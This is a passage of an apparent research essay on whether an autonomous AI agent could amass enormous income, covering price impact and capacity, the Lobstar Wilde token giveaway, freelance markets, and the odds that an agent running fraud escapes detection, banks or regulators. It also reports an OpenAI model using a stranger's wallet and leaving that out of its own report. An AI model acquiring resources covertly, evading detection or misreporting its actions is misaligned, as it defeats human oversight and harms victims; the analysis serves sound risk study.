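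Researchers still disagree about what causes the square-root law. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, object to a recent proposal that derives the law from the fact that past price changes don't predict future ones. They argue that it would require the market to work out which anonymous trades came from the same trader, and they favor an explanation based on the volumes that have to balance. Without an agreed cause, applying the law to orders much larger than anyone has measured is risky.

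### The best size for a trade

The law makes it possible to calculate how much an agent can earn from one good prediction. Suppose that the agent has an edge α, meaning that it correctly expects the price to rise by α for reasons unrelated to its own trading. It pays only a little extra for the first shares it buys and the full impact *I* for the last ones. Under a square-root law, Said shows, the average extra cost is two thirds of the final impact, so

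profit = *Q*α − (2/3) × *Y*σ*Q*√(*Q*/*V*)

The gain from the edge grows in proportion to *Q*, but the cost of impact grows as *Q* to the power 3/2, as *Optimal Trading with Linear and (small) Non-Linear Costs* (2015) also points out. Doubling the trade therefore doubles the gain and multiplies the cost by about 2.8. Profit is highest when the last share costs exactly as much extra as the agent expects to gain on it, that is, when *Y*σ√(*Q*/*V*) = α. Solving for *Q* gives the best size:

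*Q*\* = *V* × (α/*Y*σ)²

At that size, the average cost is two thirds of the edge, and the profit is *Q*\*α/3. If the agent trades 2.25 times as much, the average cost equals the edge and the profit is zero.

*The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact* (Hey et al., 2023) derives the same two-thirds rule from a more realistic model in which impact fades over time. The best size is still proportional to *V*(α/σ)², but with a different multiplier.

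Take an edge of 0.5%, a daily volatility of 2% and *Y* = 1. The best trade is then 6.25% of daily volume. In a market that trades $10 million a day, the results look like this:

| Size of trade | Share of daily volume | Average cost of impact | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $62,500 | 0.6% | 0.11% | $247 |
| $156,250 | 1.6% | 0.17% | $521 |
| $625,000 (best size) | 6.25% | 0.33% | $1,042 |
| $1,250,000 | 12.5% | 0.47% | $357 |
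| $1,406,250 | 14.1% | 0.50% | $0 |

One such trade a week would earn almost exactly what the hypothetical agent does. Increasing the trade from $62,500 to $625,000 raises the profit more than fourfold, so the agent's early results would be encouraging. But doubling the trade from there loses about two thirds of the profit. The last two rows are above 10% of daily volume, where the law is less certain, so the exact trade size at which profit reaches zero is uncertain.

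In a market that trades $10 billion a day, the best trade and the profit are both a thousand times larger, at $625 million and about $1 million.

This method's capacity is $1.4 million per trade in the smaller market, if capacity means the trade size at which the extra profit reaches zero. Investors sometimes use the word for the size at which profit is highest, as *Factor Models for Alpha Streams* (2014) does, and by that definition the capacity is $625,000. Both limits come from price impact. If the only costs were proportional to the trade, like a percentage commission, a profitable trade would stay profitable at any size.

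Copying the agent doesn't get around this limit. Bucci and colleagues found that prices respond to the net volume of all the large orders in a stock that day, however many investors placed them. If two copies of the agent spot the same opportunity and each buy $625,000 of the stock, they earn $357 in total. Three copies lose about $1,450 in total. Copies that coordinate can avoid the loss by splitting a single $625,000 purchase, but together they then earn the same $1,042 that one copy would earn alone.

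Substituting *Q*\* into the profit gives a formula for the most that the agent can earn from one trade:

maximum profit = *V*α³ / (3*Y*²σ²)

The profit an agent can make depends on the cube of its edge, so an agent that predicts prices twice as well can earn eight times as much. An edge of 0.05% in a market that trades $10 billion a day is worth only about $1,000, the same as an edge of 0.5% in a market that trades $10 million a day. This matters because large edges are hard to find in heavily traded markets, which attract the most skilled traders.

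The agent also has to know how large its edge is. Suppose the edge is really 0.5%. If the agent believes it is 0.75%, it will trade 2.25 times the most profitable amount and earn nothing. If it believes the edge is 0.25%, it will trade a quarter of that amount and still earn half the maximum profit. Hey and colleagues found a similar asymmetry for errors about impact. Traders who overestimated how quickly impact fades, or how much it levels off for larger orders, could turn a profitable prediction into a loss, while the opposite errors only reduced their profits. An agent that has traded only small amounts has little data for estimating any of these numbers.

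The calculation leaves out several costs, the largest of which is probably the cost of selling. If the impact of buying has faded by the time the agent sells, the sale costs as much as the purchase, and the maximum profit falls to a quarter, or about $260 in the smaller market. Commissions and the gap between buying and selling prices reduce it further. The agent also needs enough capital to make the trade and must be able to survive a run of bad luck. However, *Y* might be below 1. At the Tokyo average of 0.84, the maximum profit before these costs would be about $1,470 instead of $1,042.

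### The sale of the Lobstar Wilde tokens

An incident in February 2026 showed how little a thin market can absorb. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde $50,000 in cryptocurrency and told it to make $1 million. Strangers soon created a token named after the agent, LOBSTAR, and sent the agent 5% of the supply. Two days after the launch, a user on X asked the agent for about $300 worth of cryptocurrency to treat his uncle's tetanus. The agent tried to send him a small gift but transferred all of its tokens, about 53 million.

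The agent had lost track of what it owned because a crash had wiped the conversation in which it learned about its holding, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, which summarizes Pash's own account. It bought a few tokens to give away, saw a balance of 52 million, and assumed it had just bought them all.

ForkLog (2026) valued the gift at about $250,000. *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile to X sad story* (Godbole, 2026) describes a transaction record that listed it at $441,788. The recipient got about $40,000, which is 16% of the lower figure and 9% of the higher one.

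It is not quite certain that the $40,000 was for all the tokens. SolanaFloor gives the most detailed account, with blockchain data showing the recipient selling within about fifteen minutes, but it says only that he "reportedly" sold the full amount, and Godbole writes "supposedly". If he kept some of the tokens, the loss from selling was smaller than it appears.

The token's trading pool explains why he got so little. CryptoRank's *Solana AI agent ‘Lobstar’ gives away meme tokens after social media request* reports that LOBSTAR had about $300,000 of liquidity at the time. In a typical pool of this kind, half of that value is in the token and half is in an established cryptocurrency, which is what sellers receive. The pool could therefore never have paid out more than about $150,000, however many tokens he sold. A common pricing rule keeps the quantity of one asset multiplied by the quantity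 of the other constant. Under that rule, a seller who adds tokens with a nominal value of *N* to a pool with $150,000 on each side receives

$150,000 × *N* / ($150,000 + *N*)

This comes to about $94,000 if the tokens were nominally worth $250,000, and $112,000 if they were worth $441,000. He received less than half of either amount, perhaps because the pool was smaller when he sold or because other people sold first.

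He could probably have raised much more than $40,000 by waiting. The story attracted buyers, and the same tokens were soon nominally worth almost $550,000, according to SolanaFloor. Trading reached about $42 million within a day. The surge led some people on X to suspect a publicity stunt. But most tokens don't get this kind of publicity just after someone receives 5% of the supply. Realizable value is also hard to estimate for much larger holdings, such as the bitcoin that its inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, has never sold.

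### Investment funds that stop growing

Professional investors have dealt with limited capacity for decades. *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (Jonathan Berk and Richard Green, 2004) presents a model in which some fund managers are skilled, but each finds it harder to beat the market as the fund grows. Investors send more money to managers with good results, and each fund grows until investors can expect to do no better than in an index fund.

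Suppose a manager could beat the market by 6% a year with a tiny fund, and that this advantage shrinks by one percentage point for every $1 billion in the fund. With a fee of 1%, investors keep adding money until the fund reaches $5 billion. The manager then beats the market by 1% before fees, or $50 million a year, which only covers the fee. At $3 billion, the fund would have beaten the market by 3% before fees, or $90 million a year, so the extra $2 billion reduced the total gain by $40 million a year.

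An agent that reinvests everything it earns is like a fund whose investors never withdraw their money. If it measures success by how much money it controls, it could easily grow past its most profitable size without noticing, because its holdings would still be increasing.

Berk and Green's paper is theoretical, and economists disagree about how quickly returns fall in practice as a fund grows. Later work by Lubos Pastor, Robert Stambaugh and Lucian Taylor found clearer evidence that a fund's returns fall as the whole fund industry grows than that they fall as the fund itself grows. This would make a single agent's size less of a problem than the number of other traders using similar methods.

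The Medallion fund, run by the American firm Renaissance Technologies, chose to stay small. Gregory Zuckerman's history of the firm, *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), reports that Medallion earned an average of 66% a year before fees and 39% after from 1988 to 2018. Medallion used computers to find small, short-lived patterns in prices. Renaissance stopped accepting new money from outsiders in 1993 and later returned the money of the remaining outside investors. It paid out profits regularly to keep the fund from growing too large, and for years held it at around $10 billion.

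If Medallion could have reinvested all its profits and kept earning 39% a year, $10 billion would have grown to about $270 billion in ten years. The owners would have gained from this growth, and they knew more about the strategy than anyone else. Their decision to withdraw the profits is strong evidence that they didn't think the strategy would work on a much larger scale.

To manage more money, Renaissance opened a fund for outsiders in 2005 that held shares for longer than Medallion did, and suggested that the new fund might be able to handle $100 billion. Its results have been far more ordinary than Medallion's. In 2020 it lost about 20%, while Medallion reportedly gained about 76%.

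But Medallion is also one of the best arguments that an agent could get very rich by trading. A return of 66% on $10 billion is $6.6 billion a year, about two thirds of the lower end of the civilization-relevant range. A firm with a few hundred employees did this mostly with computers and data. This suggests that the best trading methods may have a capacity of billions of dollars a year, far more than $52,000 but far less than $1 trillion.

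### Selling work

An agent that sells its work faces a problem similar to price impact. It can start with the clients who most need help and pay the best. To sell more, it has to take clients who value the work less, lower its price or spend more on finding clients.

Online markets for freelance work are fairly small compared with the sums in question. In 2024, clients spent about $4 billion on Upwork, one of the largest, and roughly $1.1 billion on its competitor Fiverr. If about 77,000 agents each earned $1,000 a week on Upwork, they would take all the money clients spend there. For agents to earn $10 billion a year on Upwork, client spending would have to grow to two and a half times its 2024 level, with none of it going to human freelancers.

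The market for bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws, is smaller still. HackerOne, a leading bounty platform, said its customers paid $81 million in the year to mid-2025. That would be enough for about 1,600 agents to earn $1,000 a week each. Some large companies run their own programs, but Google's paid only about $12 million in 2024.

These totals could grow if agents made the work cheaper. If halving the price of freelance work led clients to buy four times as much, total spending would double. At that rate, a 60% price cut would raise spending on Upwork from $4 billion to $10 billion, although freelancers would have to do more than six times as much work. If clients instead bought only a little more when prices fell, total spending would shrink, though an agent with very low costs might still do well.

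*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides evidence about how buyers respond to much cheaper software. It compares more than 100,000 developers on the coding platform GitHub before and after they adopted AI tools, matching each with a similar developer from a year earlier. Developers who used every generation of tools, including autonomous agents, made 180% more commits (saved batches of code changes). They worked on 50% more projects but put out only 30% more releases (finished versions that people can install).

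Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work humans still do, such as reviewing code and preparing it for release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. If code and human review started out equally important in one stage of production, then at that elasticity, 180% more code with the same amount of review would raise output by about 24%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

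This bottleneck could disappear if agents became good enough to review and release software on their own, but they would still have to find people who wanted it. Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps in four large app marketplaces had increased moderately since mid-2025. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, had not increased in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience.

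The study suggests that an agent would struggle to earn a fortune by launching thousands of apps, but the evidence has important gaps. It leaves out the software that companies buy or build for internal use, where much of the money is. Low use could also mean that the new apps were poor, in which case better agents would do better. Quartz (2026) notes that some of the gap between code and releases may be a delay, because autonomous coding agents only became widely available in mid-2025.

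### Many markets and new products

Each limit above applies to a single market or method, but an agent can use many. Currency markets worldwide trade about $9.6 trillion a day, according to a 2025 survey by the Bank for International Settlements. Some individual shares trade more than $10 billion on a busy day. In the worked example, one trade in a market of that size earned about $1 million. If an agent made one such trade every working day in each of 38 markets, it would earn about $10 billion a year before the costs that the calculation leaves out.

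So market depth alone doesn't rule out the bottom of the civilization-relevant range. But it would be difficult to have an edge of 0.5% every day in 38 of the world's most heavily traded markets, where rivals are looking for the same opportunities. If the edge were 0.05%, the agent would earn about $10 million a year instead of $10 billion. The 38 edges would also have to be reasonably independent. Buying 38 technology shares based on one prediction about the sector is closer to one very large trade, since other traders would notice the whole sector rising and adjust their prices.

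Earning $1 trillion a year, the top of the range, is much harder this way because it would take about 3,800 markets of that depth, far more than exist.

An agent would need a great many small markets to match the capacity of a few large ones. Ten thousand markets that each trade $10 million a day have the same combined volume as ten that each trade $10 billion, and if the agent has the same edge in all of them, the maximum profit is also the same. Small markets are useful mainly because an agent may find larger edges there, and software can watch thousands of them more cheaply than people can. That could produce a very good income, but the agent would have to keep finding new edges as old ones stopped working.

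An agent can also make something that people want to buy, which is how most very large fortunes have grown. The square-root law doesn't limit this. A new product can create new spending, whereas the pool of money that agents could steal from the flawed contracts in SCONE-bench was fixed. Much of Anthropic's growth, for example, came from businesses buying a service that hardly existed a few years earlier. More often, as in the app marketplaces, people make many more products and customers ignore most of them.

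Earning $1,000 a week from price gaps is little evidence that an agent could make a very successful product. The clearest evidence would be revenue that keeps rising as the agent moves beyond its first customers, without falling prices or sharply rising advertising costs.

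## Detection: how the chance of being noticed grows with size

An operation can fail because somebody notices it and objects, even when the market is deep enough for it. This hardly matters to an agent that breaks no rules. But an agent that steals or defrauds has to accumulate a large sum before anyone stops it, and the third premise holds only if it can.

"Detection" can mean noticing, attributing or proving, which may happen years apart or not at all. Noticing means seeing something wrong, such as an odd payment or a missing sum. Attributing means linking it to whoever did it, and proving means having evidence that would satisfy a court. A man whose savings vanish notices at once, but he may never learn who took them. A bank often knows the customer's name and has suspicions, but it usually can't prove that the money came from a crime, because it may see only the previous and next steps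 in a long chain of payments. Bruun & Hjejle's *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank's Estonian branch* (2018) makes this point about money laundering. The detection hazard is the chance, per operation or per month, that someone able to act notices.

### From one operation to a million

Suppose that each operation has the same hazard *p*, and that noticing one has no effect on the others. The chance that *n* operations all pass unnoticed is then

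(1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 0.1%, the chance that a thousand operations all go unnoticed is 37%. For ten thousand, it is about 1 in 22,000. The table assumes each operation brings in $1,000.

| Hazard per operation | 52 operations ($52,000) | 1,000 ($1 million) | 10,000 ($10 million) | 1 million ($1 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59% | 0.004% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 37% | 0.005% | practically 0 |
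| 0.01% | 99.5% | 90% | 37% | practically 0 |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 99.995% | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |

The agent needs a hazard near one in a million to have even a 37% chance of taking $1 billion unnoticed, and one in ten million to have the same chance with $10 billion.

A successful first year is almost no evidence that the hazard is as low as one in a million. If 52 operations go unnoticed, an observer can say with 95% confidence only that the hazard is below about 5.6%. To be equally confident that it is below one in a million, the observer would need about three million unnoticed operations, and by then the agent would already have $3 billion.

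If an agent faces a fixed chance of detection each month, slower growth raises its total risk. An agent that compounds $50,000 at 2% a week needs almost 12 years to reach $9.6 billion. If the chance of detection is 1% a month, it has about a 24% chance of going unnoticed that long. At 5% a month, that falls below 0.1%.

The formula gives the chance that nobody notices any of the operations, which may be a stricter standard than the agent needs to meet. If the agent loses only the operations that are noticed, then at a hazard of 0.1% it loses about 1,000 in a million and keeps the proceeds of the rest. The formula matters most under common exposure, when one discovery reveals the other operations too.

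Compounding the average hazard can also be too pessimistic when the true hazard is unknown. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no one is watching and a 50% chance that the hazard is 0.2% per operation. The average is still 0.1%, but ten thousand operations have about a 50% chance of all going unnoticed, because none will be noticed if no one is watching.

### Whether bigger operations are easier to notice

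The agent could also take $1 billion in a thousand operations of $1 million each. If each had the same one-in-a-million chance of being noticed as a $1,000 operation, the chance that all of them would go unnoticed would be 99.9%. If the chance of being noticed rose in proportion to the sum, it would be 0.1% per operation, and the chance that all would go unnoticed would be 37%, the same as with a million small operations. If it were ten times higher, at 1% per operation, that chance would fall to 0.004%. The result therefore depends on whether the chance of being noticed grows faster or slower than the sum taken, and there doesn't seem to be a good general estimate of this.

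There are several reasons to expect the hazard to rise. Banks must report suspicious activity, and official guidelines often mention size. Estonia's 2011 guidelines, which Bruun & Hjejle quote, listed payments of €15,000 involving banks in riskier territories as typical grounds for suspicion. They also listed smaller periodic payments of that kind, and any unusually large payment that didn't fit a customer's normal turnover. An account could therefore attract attention just by growing a thousandfold.

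Victims also have more reason to investigate large losses. Someone who loses $20 may not bother to complain, but a company that loses $20 million can afford to hire investigators for a year. Cryptocurrency transfers appear on a public ledger, where anyone can see a large one, even years later. The ledger records addresses instead of names, so it helps more with noticing a transfer than with identifying who made it.

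However, a payment stands out only in comparison with the others around it, so a very large one may look normal at an institution that handles a lot of money. A $10 million transfer would look bizarre in a café's account but ordinary in an airline's.

### Madoff and Danske Bank

Bernard Madoff's investment firm in New York was a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with money from later ones. InvestmentNews' *Madoff scam recovery hits $10 billion, almost 60% of lost money* reports that his clients lost $17.5 billion of principal, and that their final statements also showed about $47 billion of profit that never existed. Prosecutors said the fraud began as early as the 1960s, so it may have lasted about forty years.

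People noticed Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme long before it ended. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* found that the SEC, which regulates American securities markets, received six substantive complaints between June 1992 and Madoff's confession in December 2008. The SEC carried out three examinations and two investigations, but none of them was competent.

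According to details reprinted in Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC's Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure*, an SEC official asked a financial institution for records of trades that Madoff claimed to have made through it. The institution replied that there had been no activity in the period, and the official assumed Madoff had traded elsewhere. In 2006 Madoff gave investigators his account number at the depository that was supposed to hold his clients' shares. He expected them to call the depository the next Monday and discover the fraud. They never called, and he later said he "was astonished".

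Madoff's clients had little reason to investigate, because their statements showed steady gains. Victims investigate a large loss only if they know about it. *Justice Department's Tenth Distribution Provides Over $4 Billion In Nearly Full Recovery* reports 40,930 compensated victims in 127 countries. If that many people had found their accounts empty, the fraud would have been exposed almost immediately.

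Danske Bank, the largest bank in Denmark, bought a bank in Estonia in 2007 and took on several thousand customers who lived outside Estonia, including in Russia. By the time it closed the last of these accounts in early 2016, roughly 15,000 customers with foreign links had moved about €200 billion through their accounts in about 9.5 million payments. Bruun & Hjejle, a law firm that investigated for Danske's board and also advised the bank on other matters, expected a large part of the payments to be suspicious but did not say exactly how much. The Estonian branch had reported 760 of these customers to the authorities. Investigators later examined 6,200 of the customers and found the vast majority suspicious.

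Some of the money flowing through Danske's Estonian branch looked normal. The branch handled less than half of the cross-border money passing through Estonia, according to Bloomberg's *Estonia Banks Did $500 Billion in Cross-Border Flows*. It was also a small part of Danske, had its own computer system, and kept many of its documents in Estonian or Russian.

But the sums were extraordinary for a branch of that size. bne IntelliNews' *New report alleges Danske Bank's Estonian branch handled up to €26bn* reports that they peaked at almost $30 billion in 2013, which a person familiar with the investigation called "a truly breathtaking amount for such a small branch". Global Witness' *234 billion and unpleasant matters Danske Bank Estonia* puts the total at more than nine times Estonia's GDP. That total covers nine years, so the average yearly flow was about as large as the Estonian economy.

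If each payment had a one-in-a-million chance of being noticed, the chance of all 9.5 million passing unnoticed would have been less than 0.01%. People did notice in the first year, 2007, when the Estonian regulator wrote a critical inspection report and Russia's central bank warned of possible money laundering of billions of rubles a month. The Estonian regulator informed its Danish counterpart of its findings in 2007 and four more times by 2014, according to Eesti Pank's *Exceptional release of cross border payments made by banks in Estonia*. In 2013 a bank that handled the branch's dollar payments ended the relationship and an employee blew the whistle, but the payments continued until 2015.

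Both cases better support the premise's claim that being noticed may not matter, at least for several years. Neither shows its other claim, that a huge operation can go unnoticed. Both cases are also unusual. Most frauds that fail in their first month never become famous, so the best-known cases make large frauds look more durable than they are.

Both sums also overstate what any one person gained. Even if Madoff's clients had lost the whole $17.5 billion after the 1992 complaint, the losses would average about $1.1 billion a year, roughly a tenth of the bottom of the civilization-relevant range, and he paid much of the money to other investors. The €200 billion at Danske was money passing through the bank, an average of about €13 million per customer over nine years. The Danske case therefore shows that thousands of customers can together move an enormous sum through one careless institution,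 but not that one agent could hide an income of $10 billion a year.

### Workers and customers as witnesses

In *Disorganized Crime* (Reuter, 1983), the economist Peter Reuter used police files, seized records and interviews to study illegal bookmaking, lotteries and loansharking. In New York, he found many small, often short-lived businesses competing with one another, contrary to the usual view that the Mafia controlled these markets.

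Reuter (1985), in *The Organization of Illegal Markets*, gives a general explanation. Police will usually let a minor figure go free in return for information about a more important one. Everyone in the trade knows this, so each worker or customer is a potential witness against the people above them. The person at the top has nobody more important to inform on. The risk therefore rises with both the number of people who know about the business and the importance of the person they could expose.

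Growth is expensive for an illegal business. Workers want extra pay for the risk of being caught, which rises with the number of colleagues who might talk. Advertising attracts the police as well as customers. No reputable auditor will check the books, so lenders can't tell a well-run business from a reckless one and are reluctant to lend. The business has to fund its growth from its own profits, and it often ends when its founder dies or goes to prison.

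Reuter argues that illegality makes businesses smaller than they would be if legal, but his argument doesn't establish how small. He also allows for exceptions, especially where one police force has sole authority and can sell protection to one operator. A lack of credit also matters much less when profits are very high. Reuter points out that a heroin importer might double his capital with each successful deal. An agent that compounds its capital quickly would have the same advantage.

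### What changes when the workers are software

A copy of an AI agent doesn't want a wage or fear prison, and it has nothing to gain from a deal with the police. It can also keep working after a human founder would have retired. If workers were the only witnesses, Reuter's theory would give little reason to expect an agent's operation to stay small.

But the customers, victims, bank staff and anyone who helped the agent would still be people. Agents have needed a lot of human help so far, and an accomplice who passes an identity check for an agent has as much reason to talk as a bookmaker's clerk does.

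Software agents also leave records at nearly every step, many of them on other companies' computers. Reuter's bookmakers, by contrast, kept few written records because the police could use them as evidence. An OpenAI model used a stranger's test wallet and left this out of its own report, but the company found out three months later by reviewing old activity, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI's agent ran out of crypto while completing a task*.

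When records last, the total hazard grows faster than the number of operations, because old operations remain discoverable while new ones accumulate. Suppose an agent carries out *m* operations a week, and each has a chance *h* of coming to light in every later week. After *T* weeks, the expected number of discoveries is about

*mhT*²/2

With 100 operations a week and *h* at one in a million, the expected number of discoveries is 0.14 after one year, which leaves an 87% chance of no discovery. After five years, the expected number is 3.4 and the chance of no discovery is about 3%. The agent has done five times as many operations, but the expected number of discoveries is 25 times as high.

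Copies of one model also tend to share habits more than a group of human thieves would, so someone who learns to recognize one copy may find it easier to recognize the others.

### Grimes's model of conspiracies

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, applied similar arithmetic to groups of people keeping a secret. If each of *N* people has a chance *p* of leaking it in a given year, the chance that the secret comes out within *t* years is

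*L* = 1 − e^(−*t*φ), where φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Here φ is the chance that at least one person leaks in a year.

Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that came out: the PRISM surveillance program at America's National Security Agency, misleading forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld treatment from black men with syphilis. His lowest estimate was about four in a million per person per year, and his highest was 60 times that. At the lowest estimate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% risk of exposure, compared with about 42 people at the highest.

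The data are very weak. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that the group sizes are guesses. For PRISM, Grimes used 30,000, the agency's entire staff. If only 300 people knew, the estimate of *p* from that case would be 100 times higher. Grimes chose large groups to be generous to the conspirators.

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points to a bias in the other direction. All three secrets came out, and nobody can count the ones that didn't, so people may be better at keeping secrets than the sample suggests. Hagen also argues that an exposed conspiracy hasn't necessarily failed, since the secret may have to last only until the conspirators have what they want. This argument applies well to theft, where secrecy may matter only until the money is out of reach, but less well to an agent that needs income from the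 same scheme for a decade.

The mathematics had problems too. A reader, nmrqip (2016), pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that when a group shrank over time, the model could show a falling probability that its secret had already come out, which is impossible. Grimes accepted the criticism, which doesn't affect his results for groups of constant size, and his later paper *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* adds up the changing hazard correctly. The formula also behaves oddly for very large groups. Even if a hundred million people know the secret, the chance of exposure takes at least three years to reach 95%, because φ can't exceed one.

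For AI agents, a more serious limitation is that the model counts only leaks from inside. At Grimes's lowest estimate of the leak rate, ten people could keep a secret for more than 1,200 years with a 5% risk of exposure. A large fraud run by ten people would very likely be discovered much sooner, because victims, banks and rivals can notice it without any help from the conspirators. In Grimes's model, an operation with no human insiders would never be exposed, but those outsiders could still notice it.

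### Income that does not need to hide

An agent with a lawful income can avoid most of this because it has nothing to hide from its customers or its bank, but operating openly has drawbacks.

The agent needs a legal owner, since the law generally doesn't let software itself hold money or sign contracts. Andon Labs' shop and Truth Terminal both relied on people for this. Needing an owner only slightly limits how much an AI-run business could earn, but it is a much bigger obstacle for an agent trying to acquire resources for itself, because the money belongs to the owner, who can also shut the agent down.

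The owner then has to pass identity checks. Under the European rules that applied to Danske's branch, a bank had to identify its customers and the people who ultimately owned them, and ask what each account was for. It also had to keep checking that payments fitted what it knew about the customer. Rapid growth can therefore prompt questions even about a lawful business, but an honest owner can answer them with contracts and invoices.

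Tax slows growth but doesn't limit it. If the agent earns 2% a week and pays a quarter of that in tax, it keeps 1.5%. Growing from $50,000 to $9.6 billion then takes nearly 16 years instead of nearly 12. The four-year delay is a fairly small setback compared with a 1% monthly risk of detection, which would give a secret operation only about a one-in-four chance of surviving the original 12 years.

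## How platforms and authorities respond

Supervisors in Estonia and Denmark knew about the trouble at Danske Bank for years before the payments stopped. For the fourth premise to be true, those who notice the agent must similarly be unable or unwilling to stop it, whatever its size.

An adversarial response is a change someone makes to an agent's surroundings because of something the agent did. For example, a bank might add a second identity check because an agent got through the first. If the bank has instead run the same check on every new customer for ten years, the check is a fixed obstacle. An agent that has passed a fixed obstacle fifty times will probably pass it again. Fifty successes against people who react are weaker evidence of future success, because each success gives those people another reason to change something.

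### From closed accounts to new laws

| Response | Who can take it | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|
| Closing an account | Websites, banks, cloud and AI providers | Minutes to days |
| Refusing payments | A seller's bank, often under pressure from a card network | Days to weeks |
| Freezing assets | Banks, exchanges, stablecoin issuers, courts | Under an hour to weeks |
| Seizing servers | Police, often in several countries | Months to years |
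| Sanctions | Governments | Months to years |
| New rules | Card networks, regulators, parliaments | Months to years |

A company can close an account on suspicion alone, even if the agent using it has broken no law. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 to keep Perplexity's shopping agent out of Amazon customers' accounts, even though the customers had asked the agent to shop for them. An agent that runs on a commercial model also depends on the model's developer. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group it linked to the Chinese state was using Claude for hacking, and it banned the group's accounts over about ten days as it investigated. An agent with its own copy of a downloadable model doesn't depend on the developer in this way, but it still needs computers to run on.

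The slower responses apply more widely but need more people to agree. Sanctions, which forbid a country's citizens and companies to deal with a named target, work badly when nobody controls the target. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program that mixes cryptocurrency to hide its origin. An appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury could not treat the program's unalterable code as property, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions four months later.

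### The banks behind spam

A chokepoint is a service that many operations must use and that can refuse them. The classic study of one is *Click Trajectories* (2011), in which Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues followed spam emails through to the sale. They collected nearly a billion links over three months and placed more than 100 orders for the advertised drugs, fake watches and pirated software.

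One email advertising Viagra came from a network of hijacked computers. Its link used a web address from a Russian registrar and led to a shop on a machine in Brazil, with a payment page in Turkey. A bank in Azerbaijan received the payment, and the pills arrived from India ten days later.

Most of that chain was cheap to replace. A single registrar had supplied almost 40% of the web addresses, but spammers could easily switch registrars, and a new address cost under a dollar. Hosting was available from about $30 a month. Banks were harder to replace, because few would knowingly take such customers and opening a new account took days or weeks. Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods, weighted by how much spam advertised them. Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American banks refuse card payments to the banks involved, which they could do faster than the sellers could find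 new banks.

Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) doubted that closing the three banks would end spam, because spammers had recovered from earlier setbacks. This doubt was right at first. The Latvian bank dropped nearly all of its spam-related customers in February 2011, and several of the biggest drug sellers moved from the bank in Azerbaijan to another in the same city.

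*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, tracked 40 sales networks for two years. During that time, the owners of the copied brands began making test purchases and complaining to Visa and MasterCard. According to Krebs on Security (2012), the card networks require a bank that accepts a complaint to prevent further sales of that kind or face rising fines. The account named in a complaint nearly always disappeared within 30 days.

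The sellers usually stayed in business. After 48 accounts that had drawn complaints went out of use, the next purchase went through a new bank in 69% of cases and failed in 21%. After 185 accounts went out of use without a complaint, the next purchase failed in 18% of cases, so complaints barely changed the overall chance of a seller going out of business. Among drug sellers, the next purchase failed less often after a complaint (13%) than without one (18%).

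Software was the exception, with 38% of purchases failing after a complaint, against 18% without one. The 38% represents only 6 accounts out of 16, which would be weak evidence by itself, but the networks' own announcements are consistent with it. In November 2011, one network told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A forum member wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era", meaning the trade in pirated software. McCoy and colleagues think the campaign succeeded because one large software maker pursued every seller and then each new account they opened. Complaints against the drug sellers were less consistent.

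Sellers who stayed in business also had heavy losses. Banks typically withheld 10% of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months, and a seller who lost an account often forfeited this money, in many cases more than $1 million. Several drug sellers tried to keep out undercover buyers by phoning new customers or asking for a scan of a driving licence. Real customers also disliked these checks, and one advertiser complained that only about 10% of his orders were going through. Other sellers disguised drug sales as groceries or cosmetics, or stopped selling the products of whichever brand was complaining. McCoy (2016) reports that crooked payment processors were by then sharing blacklists of suspected investigators.

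An agent could probably do much of this adapting faster than a person, and at any hour. But it could not make a bank open an account faster, and customers who refuse to send a person their driving licence will refuse to send it to an agent too.

### Stolen passwords and scarce accomplices

Password thieves face a similar bottleneck. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argues that American banks must be able to reverse or trace most transfers that need only a password, because they refund customers whose accounts a thief empties online. If a password made it easy to send money in a transfer that nobody could reverse or trace, any customer could send her own money to a secret account, blame a thief and claim the refund. Banks would lose large sums on such a guarantee, yet they offer it.

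Thieves therefore use money mules, people who receive stolen money and send it on, often believing they have a real job. For example, a thief moves $9,000 from a victim's account to the mule, who keeps $900 as commission and wires $8,100 abroad in a transfer that nobody can reverse. When the bank discovers the theft, it refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule, who loses $8,100 overall.

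When Florêncio and Herley wrote, stolen passwords were plentiful but money mules were scarce. Researchers who watched one network of infected computers for ten days found 8,310 banking passwords, a rate of about 300,000 a year. Most mules handled a single transfer, just under the $10,000 level at which banks had to file a report. Cisco claimed there might be as many as 10,000 stolen logins for each available mule. That ratio is only a vendor's estimate, but sellers were also offering logins for a few percent or less of the money in the accounts, which suggests a surplus.

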